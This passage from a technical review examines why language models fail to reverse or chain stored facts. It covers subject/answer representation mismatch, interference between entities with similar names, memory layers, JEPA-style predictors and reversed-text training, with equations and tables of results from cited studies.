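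They then compared a model that scored above 98% with one that scored below 40%. They used some of the families to estimate a matrix for every relation from each model's activations, then tested the matrices on other families. In the middle layers of the successful model, the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The transpose of the husband matrix also worked for "wife", and multiplying the matrices for husband and mother gave one that worked for "father". None of this worked in the failing model.

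The difference showed up again when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a single layer of each model to change a woman's husband to a different man. Both models learned the new fact, but only the successful one also changed its answers about the new husband's wife and children.

These experiments show that next-token training doesn't always store a fact in only one direction, but the task was easier than the usual test of the reversal curse in two ways. First, everyone in a family shared a middle and last name, which appeared in the question and narrowed the answer to about three people. The model may have needed to check only a few candidates, like the models that could reverse a fact when given four options. Second, the father in the example above appears in training both as a target (A's husband is B) and as a source (B's son is C), whereas the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues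 had one fixed role.

The evidence for the mechanism is also indirect. Kim and colleagues read the matrices off the activations but did not test whether removing the structure makes reversal fail. They suspect, but have not tested, that attention heads implement the structure. Nobody knows whether large models trained on ordinary text contain anything similar.

### Why models don't learn the rule

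In experiments by Berglund and colleagues, training on "A is B" did not change the probability of A given B, even by an amount too small to produce the answer. The lookup account explains this result. It also explains why models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, where they don't need a stored entry.

The account also holds if the storage is less like a table. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in which each source's vector came to contain the sum of all its attributes. The MLP layer only selected the attribute needed to answer the question. When the researchers froze this layer and gave the sources suitable new vectors, it worked on a new set of facts. The layer therefore applies a rule that doesn't depend on the particular facts, as symbol-like storage requires. But this kind of storage can still be one-way,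 because Tom's vector can contain Mary without Mary's vector containing Tom.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, describe a more promising form, in which the score for two entities is the dot product of their vectors, u · v, and is therefore the same in both directions. Yet when they trained transformers to memorise large networks of linked points, they still found it important to include each link in both directions to avoid the reversal curse.

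A model that can reverse facts may still store each direction separately. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to reverse facts through training with hidden tokens. The models' internal representations looked more like two separate entries, one for each direction, than like one shared fact.

A lookup table also doesn't explain why one direction should be harder to learn when a model trains on it directly. In *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, Sahasrabudhe (2025) trained GPT-2 models from scratch on random strings. After subtracting the error that no model could avoid, error on the reverse mappings was still up to 1.16 nats higher than on the forward mappings in the reported example, which corresponds to giving the right answer about a third as much probability. A plain MLP showed a much smaller gap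 on the same data.

The largest gap in this account is that it doesn't explain when models learn to reverse facts from examples. A person who saw thousands of facts stated both ways would soon reverse a new one. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on reverse questions about half of 100,000 people, but the models still failed on the other half. Kim and colleagues gave their models only 500 complete families to learn from, and some succeeded. The two experiments differ in weight decay, the number of candidates for each answer, and how densely the facts were linked, and neither shows which difference matters.

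One likely obstacle is that next-token training doesn't require a model to learn a rule, since memorising each reverse example as a new entry can reduce the loss just as well. This explains why a model may not learn a rule, but not when it will. Noroozizadeh and colleagues face the same question about the opposite result, because their models built structured representations even where a lookup table would have been just as compact and easier to find.

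## How one entity gets different representations as subject and as answer

Language models can fail to learn a rule such as "if Mary is Tom's wife, then Tom is Mary's husband", even from thousands of examples. Wang and Sun trace the failure to the way transformers represent entities. When a model names Mary Stone as Tom Smith's wife, its upper layers form a vector for Mary. If the model later reads "Mary Stone's husband is", its lower layers form another vector for her, but next-token training doesn't require the two vectors to be similar. The model may in effect treat Mary as a subject and Mary as an answer as two unrelated people.

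Nanda and Grosse et al. had suggested a similar split between subject and answer representations to explain why training on a fact doesn't store its reverse. Wang and Sun use it to explain why models also don't learn the rule that relates a fact to its reverse. In their view, the two share no representation of the people involved, so the model has no basis for learning the rule.

Wang and Sun call this problem inconsistency and expect it to be hard to fix with more data. A person who reads about the host of the 2024 Summer Olympics one day and the centre of the French Revolution another day thinks of Paris both times. A transformer could form its representations of Paris in many different layers and contexts, and it would need a general way to connect them that also works for newly learned entities. Wang and Sun also propose a separate cause, interference between entities with similar names.

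A bilinear score shows what the split would cost. Suppose that each entity has one vector for when the model reads it (s for the source, o for the target) and another for when the model predicts it (s′ and o′). The scores for a fact and its reverse are then

forward score = sᵀ M o′

reverse score = oᵀ N s′

where M is the matrix for the relation and N the matrix for its inverse. Training on the forward fact changes s, M and o′, and none of these appears in the reverse score. Now suppose that each entity has a single vector, so that s′ = s and o′ = o, and that examples about other people have taught the model that N = Mᵀ. The two scores are then equal, as in a bilinear store that the model can use from both ends, and a model that learns the fact has also learned its reverse. Transformers are more complicated than this, but the calculation shows why a model might need both a shared vector and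 examples of the rule.

### Reversal without names

Wang and Sun first tested whether ordinary transformers can learn reversal when each entity has a single vector. They gave every entity and relation its own learnable embedding, with no name attached. For each of six pairs of inverse relations, they matched entities one to one at random and wrote every match as two facts, one in each direction.

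Wang and Sun trained standard GPT-2-style transformers for 3 million steps to predict the second entity in each fact. They divided the entities into a learning group and a test group. For the learning group, the training data contained both directions of every fact. For the test group, it contained one direction, chosen at random, and the model had to infer the other. The learning group had between 2,500 and 100,000 entities, with three test entities for every five learning entities.

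They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. For each question, the model ranks all the candidates, and the question scores 1 if the right one comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores. Random ranking would score about 0.002 with the smallest set of entities. The table shows the scores on the unseen direction.

| Layers | 2,500 learning entities | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
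|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.823 | 0.861 | 0.947 | 0.964 |
| 6 | 0.890 | 0.858 | 0.951 | 0.861 |
| 12 | 0.810 | 0.878 | 0.951 | 0.960 |
| 18 | 0.823 | 0.850 | 0.944 | 0.975 |

Even the lowest score, 0.81, means that the right entity ranked first in at least 62% of questions, since any lower rank scores at most 0.5. The scores are slightly inflated, because Wang and Sun reported each model's best result on the test questions during training. Still, a model with a standard architecture can clearly learn the rule of reversal from next-token training, without any reversed text for the test entities.

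This set-up passes the role test by design, because the model compares its predictions with the same embeddings it takes as input. Passing it may not be enough without many examples. Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer transformer also had a single token for each entity but failed after training on only 140 pairs in both directions, whereas Wang and Sun's models trained on thousands.

### Adding names

Wang and Sun then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name. They used 50,000 learning entities, with ten sharing each token. With standard training on these names, accuracy on the unseen direction was 0.0%, however many layers the model had.

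Tying the model's embeddings, which means using the same table of token vectors for reading and for predicting, also made no difference. Tying gives the token "Mary" the same vector for input and output, but the table has no entry for Mary Stone. The model still has to build a vector for her from the two tokens of her name when it reads them, and from Tom and the relation when it predicts her name.

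The names are therefore the obstacle, but the experiment doesn't show which aspect of them matters, because adding them changed several things at once. The model now had to assemble each entity from its parts, distinguish entities that shared a token, and produce two tokens in the right order.

### Predicting an entity instead of a word

Wang and Sun tested their diagnosis by building a model in which the two representations have to match. It follows the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. A JEPA model predicts a representation of the missing content instead of the content itself.

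In Wang and Sun's version, a "recognition module" of one to three transformer layers reads a name and produces one vector for the entity. A "semantic module" on top of it takes the vectors for Tom Smith and "wife" and produces a prediction, p. The training target is the vector that the recognition module produces when it reads "Mary Stone". The loss is a standard one called InfoNCE. Leaving out a scaling factor, it has the form

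L = −log [ exp(p · z_Mary) / Σₖ exp(p · zₖ) ]

where z_Mary is the target vector and the sum runs over Mary and the other entities in the same training batch. Training pulls the prediction towards Mary's vector and pushes it away from the others. Without this contrast, the model could match every target perfectly by giving all entities the same vector.

The recognition module also supplies the input when a question is about Mary, so the model has to predict Mary as an answer in the same form in which it reads her as a subject. The model still has to learn the rule from the learning entities, which appear in both directions. The next table gives the mean reciprocal rank on the unseen direction, averaged over three training runs.

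| Semantic layers for each recognition layer | 1 recognition layer | 2 recognition layers | 3 recognition layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.864 | 0.814 | 0.533 |
| 3 | 0.594 | 0.565 | 0.371 |
| 6 | 0.573 | 0.402 | 0.230 |

The smallest model did nearly as well as the models without names, but performance fell sharply as models got deeper. Depth had made little difference without names, so the decline is probably related to the names. Wang and Sun attribute it to interference between similar names. Special memory layers that reduce this interference helped the JEPA model but not a standard transformer, which supports their view that inconsistency is a separate problem.

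The result only partly supports the diagnosis, because Wang and Sun built much of the solution into the design. They specified which tokens make up a name, where to find the entity's vector, and that the next thing to predict is another entity. An ordinary language model would have to learn all this from running text, where the next token may not be part of an entity. Wang and Sun acknowledge that their design depends on knowing where the concepts are, and that it enforces consistency only between an entity's roles as subject and as answer.

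Some of the JEPA model's improvement may come from its task, because it only had to produce a vector closer to the right entity than to any other, whereas the standard transformer had to spell out the name. Wang and Sun also inferred the mismatch in standard transformers from those models' failure to reverse facts, without directly comparing an entity's subject and answer vectors. Their experiments show that a shared representation makes reversal learnable, given enough examples. It isn't strictly necessary, because Coda-Forno and colleagues found models that could reverse facts while apparently storing each direction separately.

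### Chaining two stored facts

Two-step questions test the mismatch more directly. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing out any steps, a model has to find John Lennon and then look up his spouse. Lennon, whom researchers call the bridge entity, is the answer in the first fact and the subject of the second. If the model fails, the cause could be an inability to use one entity in both roles. A one-way lookup can't explain the failure, because the model uses both facts in the direction it learned them.

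Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented sets of facts. Each set gave a person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 of the sets, the training data also included the combined question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The researchers tested the combined question on the other 243. The models had learned the single facts and could generally combine them if they first wrote out the spouse's name, but without this step they did no better than chance.

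Balesni and colleagues suggest an explanation similar to Wang and Sun's. Training shapes the vector for the spouse to produce the right name, and that vector may not work as the input to a second lookup. Writing out the name avoids the problem because the model then processes it like any other text. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) reports a similar gap in a set of 100,000 people. For held-out people, models rarely answered questions such as "What is the birthday of X's friend?" correctly, even when they had learned both who the friend was and the friend's birthday.

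A simpler explanation is that the model finds the bridge entity too late. If the second fact is stored in layer 10 and the bridge entity emerges in layer 20, the model has already passed the layer it needs. *Back Attention* (2025) describes something like this in a model that looks up related entities mainly in layers 20–31. In some questions the model got wrong, information about the bridge entity arrived only at layer 28, leaving few layers for the second lookup.

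Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones. The model still failed to combine them. The researchers also point out that facts stored in random layers would be in the right order about half the time, so layer order alone can't explain chance-level accuracy.

### A second copy in the upper layers

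Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on random facts about 2,000 entities. They built chains from 95% of the facts and included many of these chains in the training data. The other 5% appeared only as single facts. The models learned to chain facts from the larger group in new combinations, although this took about 50 times as long as memorising the training data. They had still not learned to chain facts from the smaller group after 2 million steps.

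Wang and colleagues used activation patching to find out why. The first five layers found the bridge entity, and the layers above looked up the second fact. The model therefore needed another copy of each second fact in its upper layers, but training created no pressure to store one for a fact that had never come second in a chain. The model could compare two entities' ages even when it had seen those facts only on their own, because it could look up both ages at the same time in the lower layers. Two-token names slowed the learning of chains but didn't prevent it, so they are not always a barrier to generalisation.

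In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) kept some facts from ever coming second in a training chain. The model could still use these facts when they came first, but it failed whenever one had to come second, so it clearly did not pass the role test.

Ye and colleagues' results are also a reason not to rely on what researchers can decode from a model's activations. The team could already decode the bridge entity from a middle layer 92% of the time before the model could chain facts in new combinations. The model learned to chain facts only as the vectors that different facts produced for the same entity became more similar.

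Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, measured the mismatch between layers by comparing the vector for a bridge entity in layer 5 with the vector for the same entity in layer 1 when the model read it as input. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was −0.003, so the two vectors pointed in essentially unrelated directions.

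They then made the top four layers use the same weights as the bottom four, so that each vector passed through the same layers twice. The similarity rose to 0.81, and accuracy on chains whose facts the model had seen only on their own rose from near chance to 84%. The gain was smaller in a Llama-style model, which reached 54%. On Wikidata facts in ordinary language, the two kinds of model reached 66% and 62%. Wang and colleagues had found a similar benefit from sharing layers, but *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) cautions that such models may transfer less well to new facts than expected.

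Sharing weights makes the vectors agree, but it also gives the second lookup access to facts stored for the first. The improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model lacked a usable vector or a second copy of the fact. Zhang and colleagues also got better results by training only the upper layers on the missing facts, which suggests that the missing copy was at least part of the problem.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, tested whether the vector a model produces when predicting an entity also works as an input for that entity. They ran a small GPT-2 model on the first fact and took the vector from the position where the model predicts the bridge entity. They then put this vector where the model would normally read that entity in the second fact. The model completely failed to give the right answer, although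 it knew the second fact.

### Repairing the bridge in large models

In large models, the evidence points more clearly to the form of the vector. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 7 to 8 billion weights on changed facts, such as a new citizenship for a known person. The test questions combined each changed fact with a second fact that the models already knew about the new entity, such as the country's head of state. The models recalled the new facts 97–100% of the time and knew 86–91% of the second facts. They answered only 30% of the combined questions, compared with 51–54% when both facts came from their original training.

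Shi then used activation patching to correct the bridge entity's representation. In a question about "the country of citizenship" of a person, Shi replaced the vector at the end of this phrase with the vector the original model forms for "Japan" when it reads "This is about Japan". On one set of test questions, this raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 21–28%, depending on the fine-tuning method, to 54–55%. The other two models reached 35–45% and 45–51%. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The second fact was therefore available, and the model could use it when the entity was represented as it normally is when the model reads its name.

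Shi also built this requirement into training by adding the term

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

where h is the model's vector at the end of the phrase and e is the vector the original model forms on reading the new entity. Accuracy on the combined questions rose from 30% to 62–71%, higher than for facts from the models' original training. Shi then replaced e with the direction that makes the model output the word "Japan". Accuracy was only 22–23%, worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. The two forms don't have to conflict, however. A vector taken from a point where the model was about to copy "Japan" from the prompt worked fairly well, with 49–67% accuracy.

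Most of these edits replaced an older fact, so the models may have failed partly because they were still using the old one. A test with invented people, based on one by Balesni and colleagues, avoids this problem. Fine-tuning linked each person to a real entity, and each question required a fact the model had already learned about that entity. Llama 3 answered 17% of the questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning, 49% with Shi's extra term, and 67% when the questions named the entity directly.

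A correct answer to a combined question doesn't always mean that the model went through the bridge entity. Lin, Chen and Xu found that fine-tuned models that answered correctly also gave the right answer a higher probability when the question left out the first relation, as in "the novel was born in the city of". This suggests a direct link from the first source to the final answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer is often decodable at least as early as the bridge entity, which doesn't fit a simple sequence of two lookups. But given what Ye and colleagues found about decoding, this doesn't show which of the two the model was using.

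Chaining also differs from reversal because naming the head of state only requires a fact that the model already stores with Japan as the subject, whereas reversing a fact requires one that training never stored. This may be why ordinary fine-tuning leaves some ability to chain facts but almost none to reverse them. Fixing the mismatch between an entity's representations as subject and as answer would be enough for chaining, but reversal also requires the model to have learned the rule that links a fact to its reverse.

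Models chain facts much more reliably when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested recent DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. When the models had to recall the facts from memory, they correctly answered 37–64% of two-step questions, although they knew every fact involved. When the prompt gave the facts under invented names, they correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three steps. In a prompt, the bridge entity's name appears in both facts, so the model can read it in both roles.

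## How facts about similar names interfere during learning

Wang and Sun's other proposed cause of the reversal curse is entanglement. When a transformer is trained on a fact about Mary Stone, the update also shifts its representation of Mary Jones, because the model uses the same weights to build both. Unlike a record in a database, the information the network stores about one person therefore depends partly on which other people it was trained on.

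### How one update spreads

Suppose that a layer forms vectors a and b for two entities by multiplying their hidden activations, α and β, by the same weight matrix W:

a = Wα and b = Wβ

Let L be the training loss, and let g_a and g_b be its gradients with respect to a and b. Training would ideally move each vector against its own gradient. But it can only change W, and the gradient for W combines the two:

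∂L/∂W = g_a αᵀ + g_b βᵀ

One training step subtracts η times this from W, where η is the learning rate. If the activations stay the same, multiplying the new W by α gives

new a = a − η [(α · α) g_a + (α · β) g_b]

The first term is the intended update, scaled by the squared length of α. The second is b's update, which affects a in proportion to the overlap between α and β.

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), then α · α = 2 and α · β = 1, so the unwanted part has half the weight of the wanted part. With η = 0.1, g_a = (1, 0) and g_b = (0, 1), a moves by (−0.2, −0.1) when it should have moved only along the first coordinate.

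Two people with the same first name would have these activations in a very simple model. The three coordinates stand for "Stone", "Mary" and "Jones", and each person's activation is the sum of the vectors for the tokens in her name, so Mary Stone is (1, 1, 0) and Mary Jones is (0, 1, 1). Real activations are less tidy, but names that share a token still tend to start with similar vectors.

The unwanted part disappears when α and β are at right angles. Wang and Sun's experiment without names met this condition at the input by giving every entity its own embedding. Looking up an embedding is the same as multiplying a table of weights by a one-hot vector, and the one-hot vectors of different entities are at right angles. Later layers could still mix the entities, but the models learned to reverse facts well.

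In Wang and Sun's two-token names, ten entities shared each token, so each entity shared a first or last name with 18 others. Suppose that each of the 18 overlaps with it as in the example, and that their gradients are about equally long and point in unrelated directions. The unwanted parts then partly cancel, and their total is about ½ × √18, or 2.1 times the wanted part. If only two entities share each token, the total is about 0.7 times the wanted part.

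A model can still memorise its training facts under these conditions, because damage to those facts raises the loss and later training steps repair the damage. The reverse of a one-way fact never appears in the training text, so no training step repairs it directly. This may be why models that recall their training facts perfectly can be so poor at the unseen direction.

The same kind of term appears in networks of any shape. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives it for a step of training on one example, u, and its effect on the prediction for another, o. For a small learning rate, the change in the predicted probabilities for o is approximately

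η · A(o) · K(o, u) · (target for u − prediction for u)

where A converts changes in the model's raw scores into changes in probability, and K measures how far the two examples rely on the same weights. For a single matrix, K reduces to the overlap α · β. In a deep network K itself changes during training, so a model could in principle learn to keep two entities apart.

### More shared names, deeper models and wider models

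Wang and Sun tested this account mainly with their JEPA model, which predicts an entity's vector instead of the words of its name. They relied less on a standard transformer because it already scored zero on reversal once entities had names. Reversal got worse as more entities shared each first or last name, as the update rule predicts. Ma and colleagues found that shorter names reverse better.

The derivation doesn't by itself explain why reversal also got worse in deeper models, because it covers one layer and treats the activations going into it as fixed. In a deep model, those activations come from lower layers that also share weights between entities, so interference could build up from layer to layer. But deeper models can be harder to train for other reasons, so the effect of depth is weaker evidence for entanglement than the effect of shared names.

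Widening the model's vectors from 768 to 1,280 dimensions helped only a little, roughly as expected. Two random vectors in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so the wider vectors reduce accidental overlap by less than a quarter, from 0.036 to 0.028. They don't reduce overlap that comes from a shared name.

### Giving each entity its own slots

Memory layers helped much more. A memory layer replaces an ordinary MLP layer with a large table of slots, each of which has a key and a value. Unlike the keys and values in attention, which the model computes afresh for every prompt, these are weights that it learns in training. As Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, describe the lookup, the layer turns its input into a query q, picks the k slots whose keys match q best, and adds up their values:

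sᵢ = exp(keyᵢ · q) / Σⱼ exp(keyⱼ · q)

y = Σᵢ sᵢ valueᵢ

Both sums run over only the k chosen slots. In the derivation's terms, the values replace W, and α becomes a long vector that is zero except at those slots. Two entities that use different slots have no overlap, so learning about one doesn't change the values for the other. If each uses two slots with equal weight and they share one, the unwanted part again has half the weight of the wanted part.

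A large enough table makes accidental sharing rare. If two entities each picked 32 slots at random from a million, they would share a slot about one time in a thousand. Comparing a query with a million keys would be slow, but *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019) introduced keys built from two halves. A thousand options for each half give a million keys, and the layer can find the best matches by searching only the two lists of halves.

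Wang and Sun compared a widened model with a memory-layer model of nearly equal size; one had 61.4 million weights and the other 61.1 million. The number of weights therefore can't explain why memory layers did so much better. The models differed in how they used their weights, since every entity passes through all the weights of an ordinary layer but only a few slots of a memory layer.

Memory layers on their own did not rescue a standard transformer, so interference can't be the whole explanation of the reversal curse.

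Memory layers also don't guarantee that entities are stored separately. The model has to learn queries that send them to different slots, and similar names start out with similar queries. The model also uses some slots for many purposes. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues found that a model with a memory layer still lost much of its old knowledge when they taught it new facts by fine-tuning every slot it used for those facts.

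They got much better results by updating only the slots that a new fact used heavily and that ordinary text seldom used. After they taught a model with 1.3 billion weights 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%. In comparable models without a memory layer, the score fell by 89% when they updated all the weights and by 71% with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added memory layers to models that had already finished their main training, and also found little forgetting.

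Memory layers work in much larger models than Wang and Sun's. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, trained models with up to 128 billion weights in their memory layers. These models outperformed ordinary models that used more than twice as much computation, and the gains were largest on factual tasks. Better factual recall is consistent with less interference, but it could also come from the extra storage. The experiments didn't test whether the models could reverse a fact.

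### Interference in existing language models

Wang and Sun's models are small and were trained only on invented entities. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, looked for the same kind of interference in an already trained model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They taught it which countries invented places were in, then tested whether it retained facts it had learned earlier.

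Some of the places had names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million places whose names resembled real ones, its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Limited capacity or a learned tendency to guess would not alone explain this difference, because either should have reduced accuracy by similar amounts with both kinds of name.

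Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens in the name-like place names with random tokens. The next table shows each kind's last-layer cosine similarity to real cities before fine-tuning, and the damage after training on 10,000 new facts.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on old facts (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
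| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Parts of real names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a formula much like Wang and Sun's. They treat the model's knowledge as a matrix that links a vector k for each subject to an output direction u for each answer. Training on a new fact changes the score of an answer y to an old question by

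η · (u_y · (u_new − ū)) · (k_new · k_old)

where u_new is the direction of the new fact's answer and ū is the average direction of the model's current predictions. The last factor is again an overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes the model towards placing Milan in Greece, to the extent that the vectors for Bergadena and Milan overlap.

In Kaplan and colleagues' model, the risk to an old fact grows with the number of new facts multiplied by the average squared overlap. They present this formula as a way to rank conditions by damage, not to predict the amount, but the raw similarities in the table give the wrong order. A million random identifiers would give a total of about 1,000,000 × 0.45², or 200,000, compared with 5,000 for 10,000 name-like places, yet the identifiers did less damage. One likely reason is that raw activations have a large part in common regardless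 of the name, so their cosine similarity overstates the overlap that matters.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, measured overlap in a way that corrects for this. They studied knowledge editing, in which researchers change a single fact by altering a model's weights directly, and derived how much an edit to subject i spills over to subject j:

p(i, j) = (kᵢᵀ C⁻¹ kⱼ) / (kᵢᵀ C⁻¹ kᵢ)

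Without C⁻¹, this would be the ratio of unwanted to wanted update, which was one half in the earlier example. C measures how activations vary together across many subjects, and multiplying by its inverse reduces the weight of directions that most subjects share. After this correction, the activations for most pairs of subjects in Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 were close to right angles, which was not the tendency in the raw activations.

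There were exceptions. In the first layer of several GPT models, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky had a p above 0.95. According to Hu and colleagues, changing Mayakovsky's native language to French at this layer would make the model give French for Bukovsky too. The pair "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" reached 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, but the names in each pair also end in the same characters, so the overlap may come partly from spelling.

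Overlap was generally smaller in larger models of the same family, so entanglement may be less severe in today's largest models. However, the researchers studied no model with more than 13 billion weights.

These studies confirm that learning or editing one fact can damage other facts about similar names. But they measured damage to facts the models already knew, so they don't show that interference stops models from learning to reverse facts. The main evidence that it does still comes from Wang and Sun's small models.

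### Chaining stored equations

Wang and Sun showed that a model can use reversal to solve large arithmetic problems whose equations are stored in its weights. It does this by forward chaining, which means starting from known values and working out what follows. The task was inspired by *GSM-Infinite* (2025), a benchmark that generates arithmetic problems of any length and complexity from graphs of linked quantities.

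Suppose a model has learned two equations, "b is a plus 2" and "c is b plus 3", and is told that a is 1. To work forward from a, it has to find the equation that uses a. But training presented that equation with b first, so a one-way lookup finds it from b and not from a. The step from b to c has the same problem. A model that can reverse what it has learned can go from a to b to c and find that c is 6.

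Wang and Sun's model, which stored the equations in its weights, outperformed leading language models of 2025, even though those models had the equations in the prompt and wrote out long chains of reasoning. This is impressive because models usually handle relations between facts far better when the facts are in the prompt. But Wang and Sun's model was built for this kind of problem and the others were general-purpose, so the result doesn't show that storing facts in the weights is better in general.

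The comparison models are also out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, released in 2026, scored 96.3% on a test of finding items in prompts of 512,000 to 1 million tokens, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding items is easier than chaining equations, but a model has to find the equations in a long prompt before it can chain them, so newer models would probably narrow the gap.

### When one entity has several names

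Wang and Sun acknowledge that memory layers work in their experiments partly because every entity has exactly one name. In ordinary text, the same person can have several names, such as Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens. If the two names use separate slots, what the model learns about Twain doesn't change what it has stored for Clemens. The same separation that keeps facts about Mary Stone from interfering with facts about Mary Jones would then hinder learning about people with more than one name.

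This is hard to avoid because, under the update rule, the overlap α · β controls how much of b's update reaches a, whether or not that is desirable. Mary Stone and Mary Jones should overlap little despite their similar names, while Twain and Clemens should overlap a lot because they are the same person. A layer that separates entities by name alone gets both cases wrong unless earlier layers have already identified the person.

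Ordinary language models can partly work out which entity a name refers to. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) studied five models on text in which one name could refer to several entities and one entity could have several names. Their internal representations identified the right entity better than simpler baselines did. According to the paper, some overlap between entities is useful, since painters, musicians and novelists are all artists and share many traits. A memory layer would therefore need to come after the model has identified the entity, and its slots would need to distinguish people without losing what they have in common.

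## Training on reversed text and predicting in both directions

A more direct remedy for the reversal curse is to train the model to predict the source from the target. Researchers have done this either by rearranging the training text or by changing which tokens the model has to predict.

### Why rewording a fact doesn't help

Training on more text about a fact doesn't teach a model to answer reverse questions if the order stays the same. Berglund and colleagues had already used 30 paraphrases of each one-way fact, and reversal still failed. Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, measured how much rewording and reordering each contribute. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights on the invented celebrities and scored each answer by the share of the right words it contained. For name-first facts,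 same-order paraphrases raised the score from 37% to 91% on forward questions, but only from 0.0% to 0.4% on reverse questions.

They repeated the test with 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025 and ten paraphrases of each. On reverse questions, the model scored 28% without paraphrases, 40% with paraphrases that kept the order of the information, and 63% with paraphrases that changed the order.

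In the earlier toy matrix, "Tom's wife is Mary" and "Tom married Mary" both strengthen the same entry in Tom's row. Only a sentence that puts Mary first changes Mary's row, which is the one used to answer a reverse question.

The wording of the relation matters much less than the order of the names. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, trained four copies of LLaMA-7B on the same 1,513 celebrities and their parents, each with a different sentence pattern. The copy trained on "A's father is B" answered "A is whose child?" correctly 94% of the time, although the question used the inverse relation. That copy never scored above 10% when the question gave the parent's name. The copy trained on "B's child is A" scored at least 98% when the question gave the parent, whichever relation the question used, and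 at most 1.3% when it gave the child.

LLaMA could therefore easily switch between "father" and "child", as long as it started from the name that came first in training. Worked examples in the prompt, which showed how to state the trained fact and then reverse it, barely helped. To follow them, the model would first have had to recall the fact from the name that came second.

### Reversed copies with whole names

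Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, added a reversed copy of every training text. The model still predicts the next token from left to right, but in the reversed copy this means predicting the beginning of the sentence from its end. They compare the reversed text to a second language the model learns alongside the ordinary one. They tried several ways of reversing a text, shown here for "Tom Cruise was born to Mary Lee Pfeiffer".

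| Method | Reversed copy |
|---|---|
| Word by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to born was Cruise Tom |
| Names kept whole | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to born was Tom Cruise |
| Random segments | Lee Pfeiffer / born to Mary / Tom Cruise was |

The random segments change each time the text comes up in training, and choosing them doesn't require running a program to find the names.

Reversing training text worked reliably only when names could stay whole. In a test with names made of code words, the training data contained every fact in one order and half of them in the other. Standard training scored 0% on the reversed facts missing from the data. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% with two-word names, 16.9% with three-word names and 2.0% with five-word names. Reversing the text but keeping each name in its original word order scored 100% at every length, as did reversing the order of random segments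 if the segments could be at least as long as a name.

Tests on biographies of 100,000 invented people show why. Given all six of a person's attributes, a model trained on word-by-word reversals gave the right last name 99.3% of the time but never the right full name. The last name always came before the first name in its reversed text, so it had learned to get from the attributes to "Pfeiffer" but not to "Mary". A model trained on reversals that kept names whole gave the right full name 99.0% of the time, but the right last name alone only 0.3% of the time. Each model had learned to get from the attributes to whichever part of the name came first in its reversed text. A model with an item standing for the person, as the role test requires, should be able to start its answer with either name.

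The models' accuracy was also close to zero when the question gave only a birth date. In the reversed biographies, the name came after all the other attributes, so the models had learned to predict it from all of them together. When the question gave three attributes, accuracy rose to 88%.

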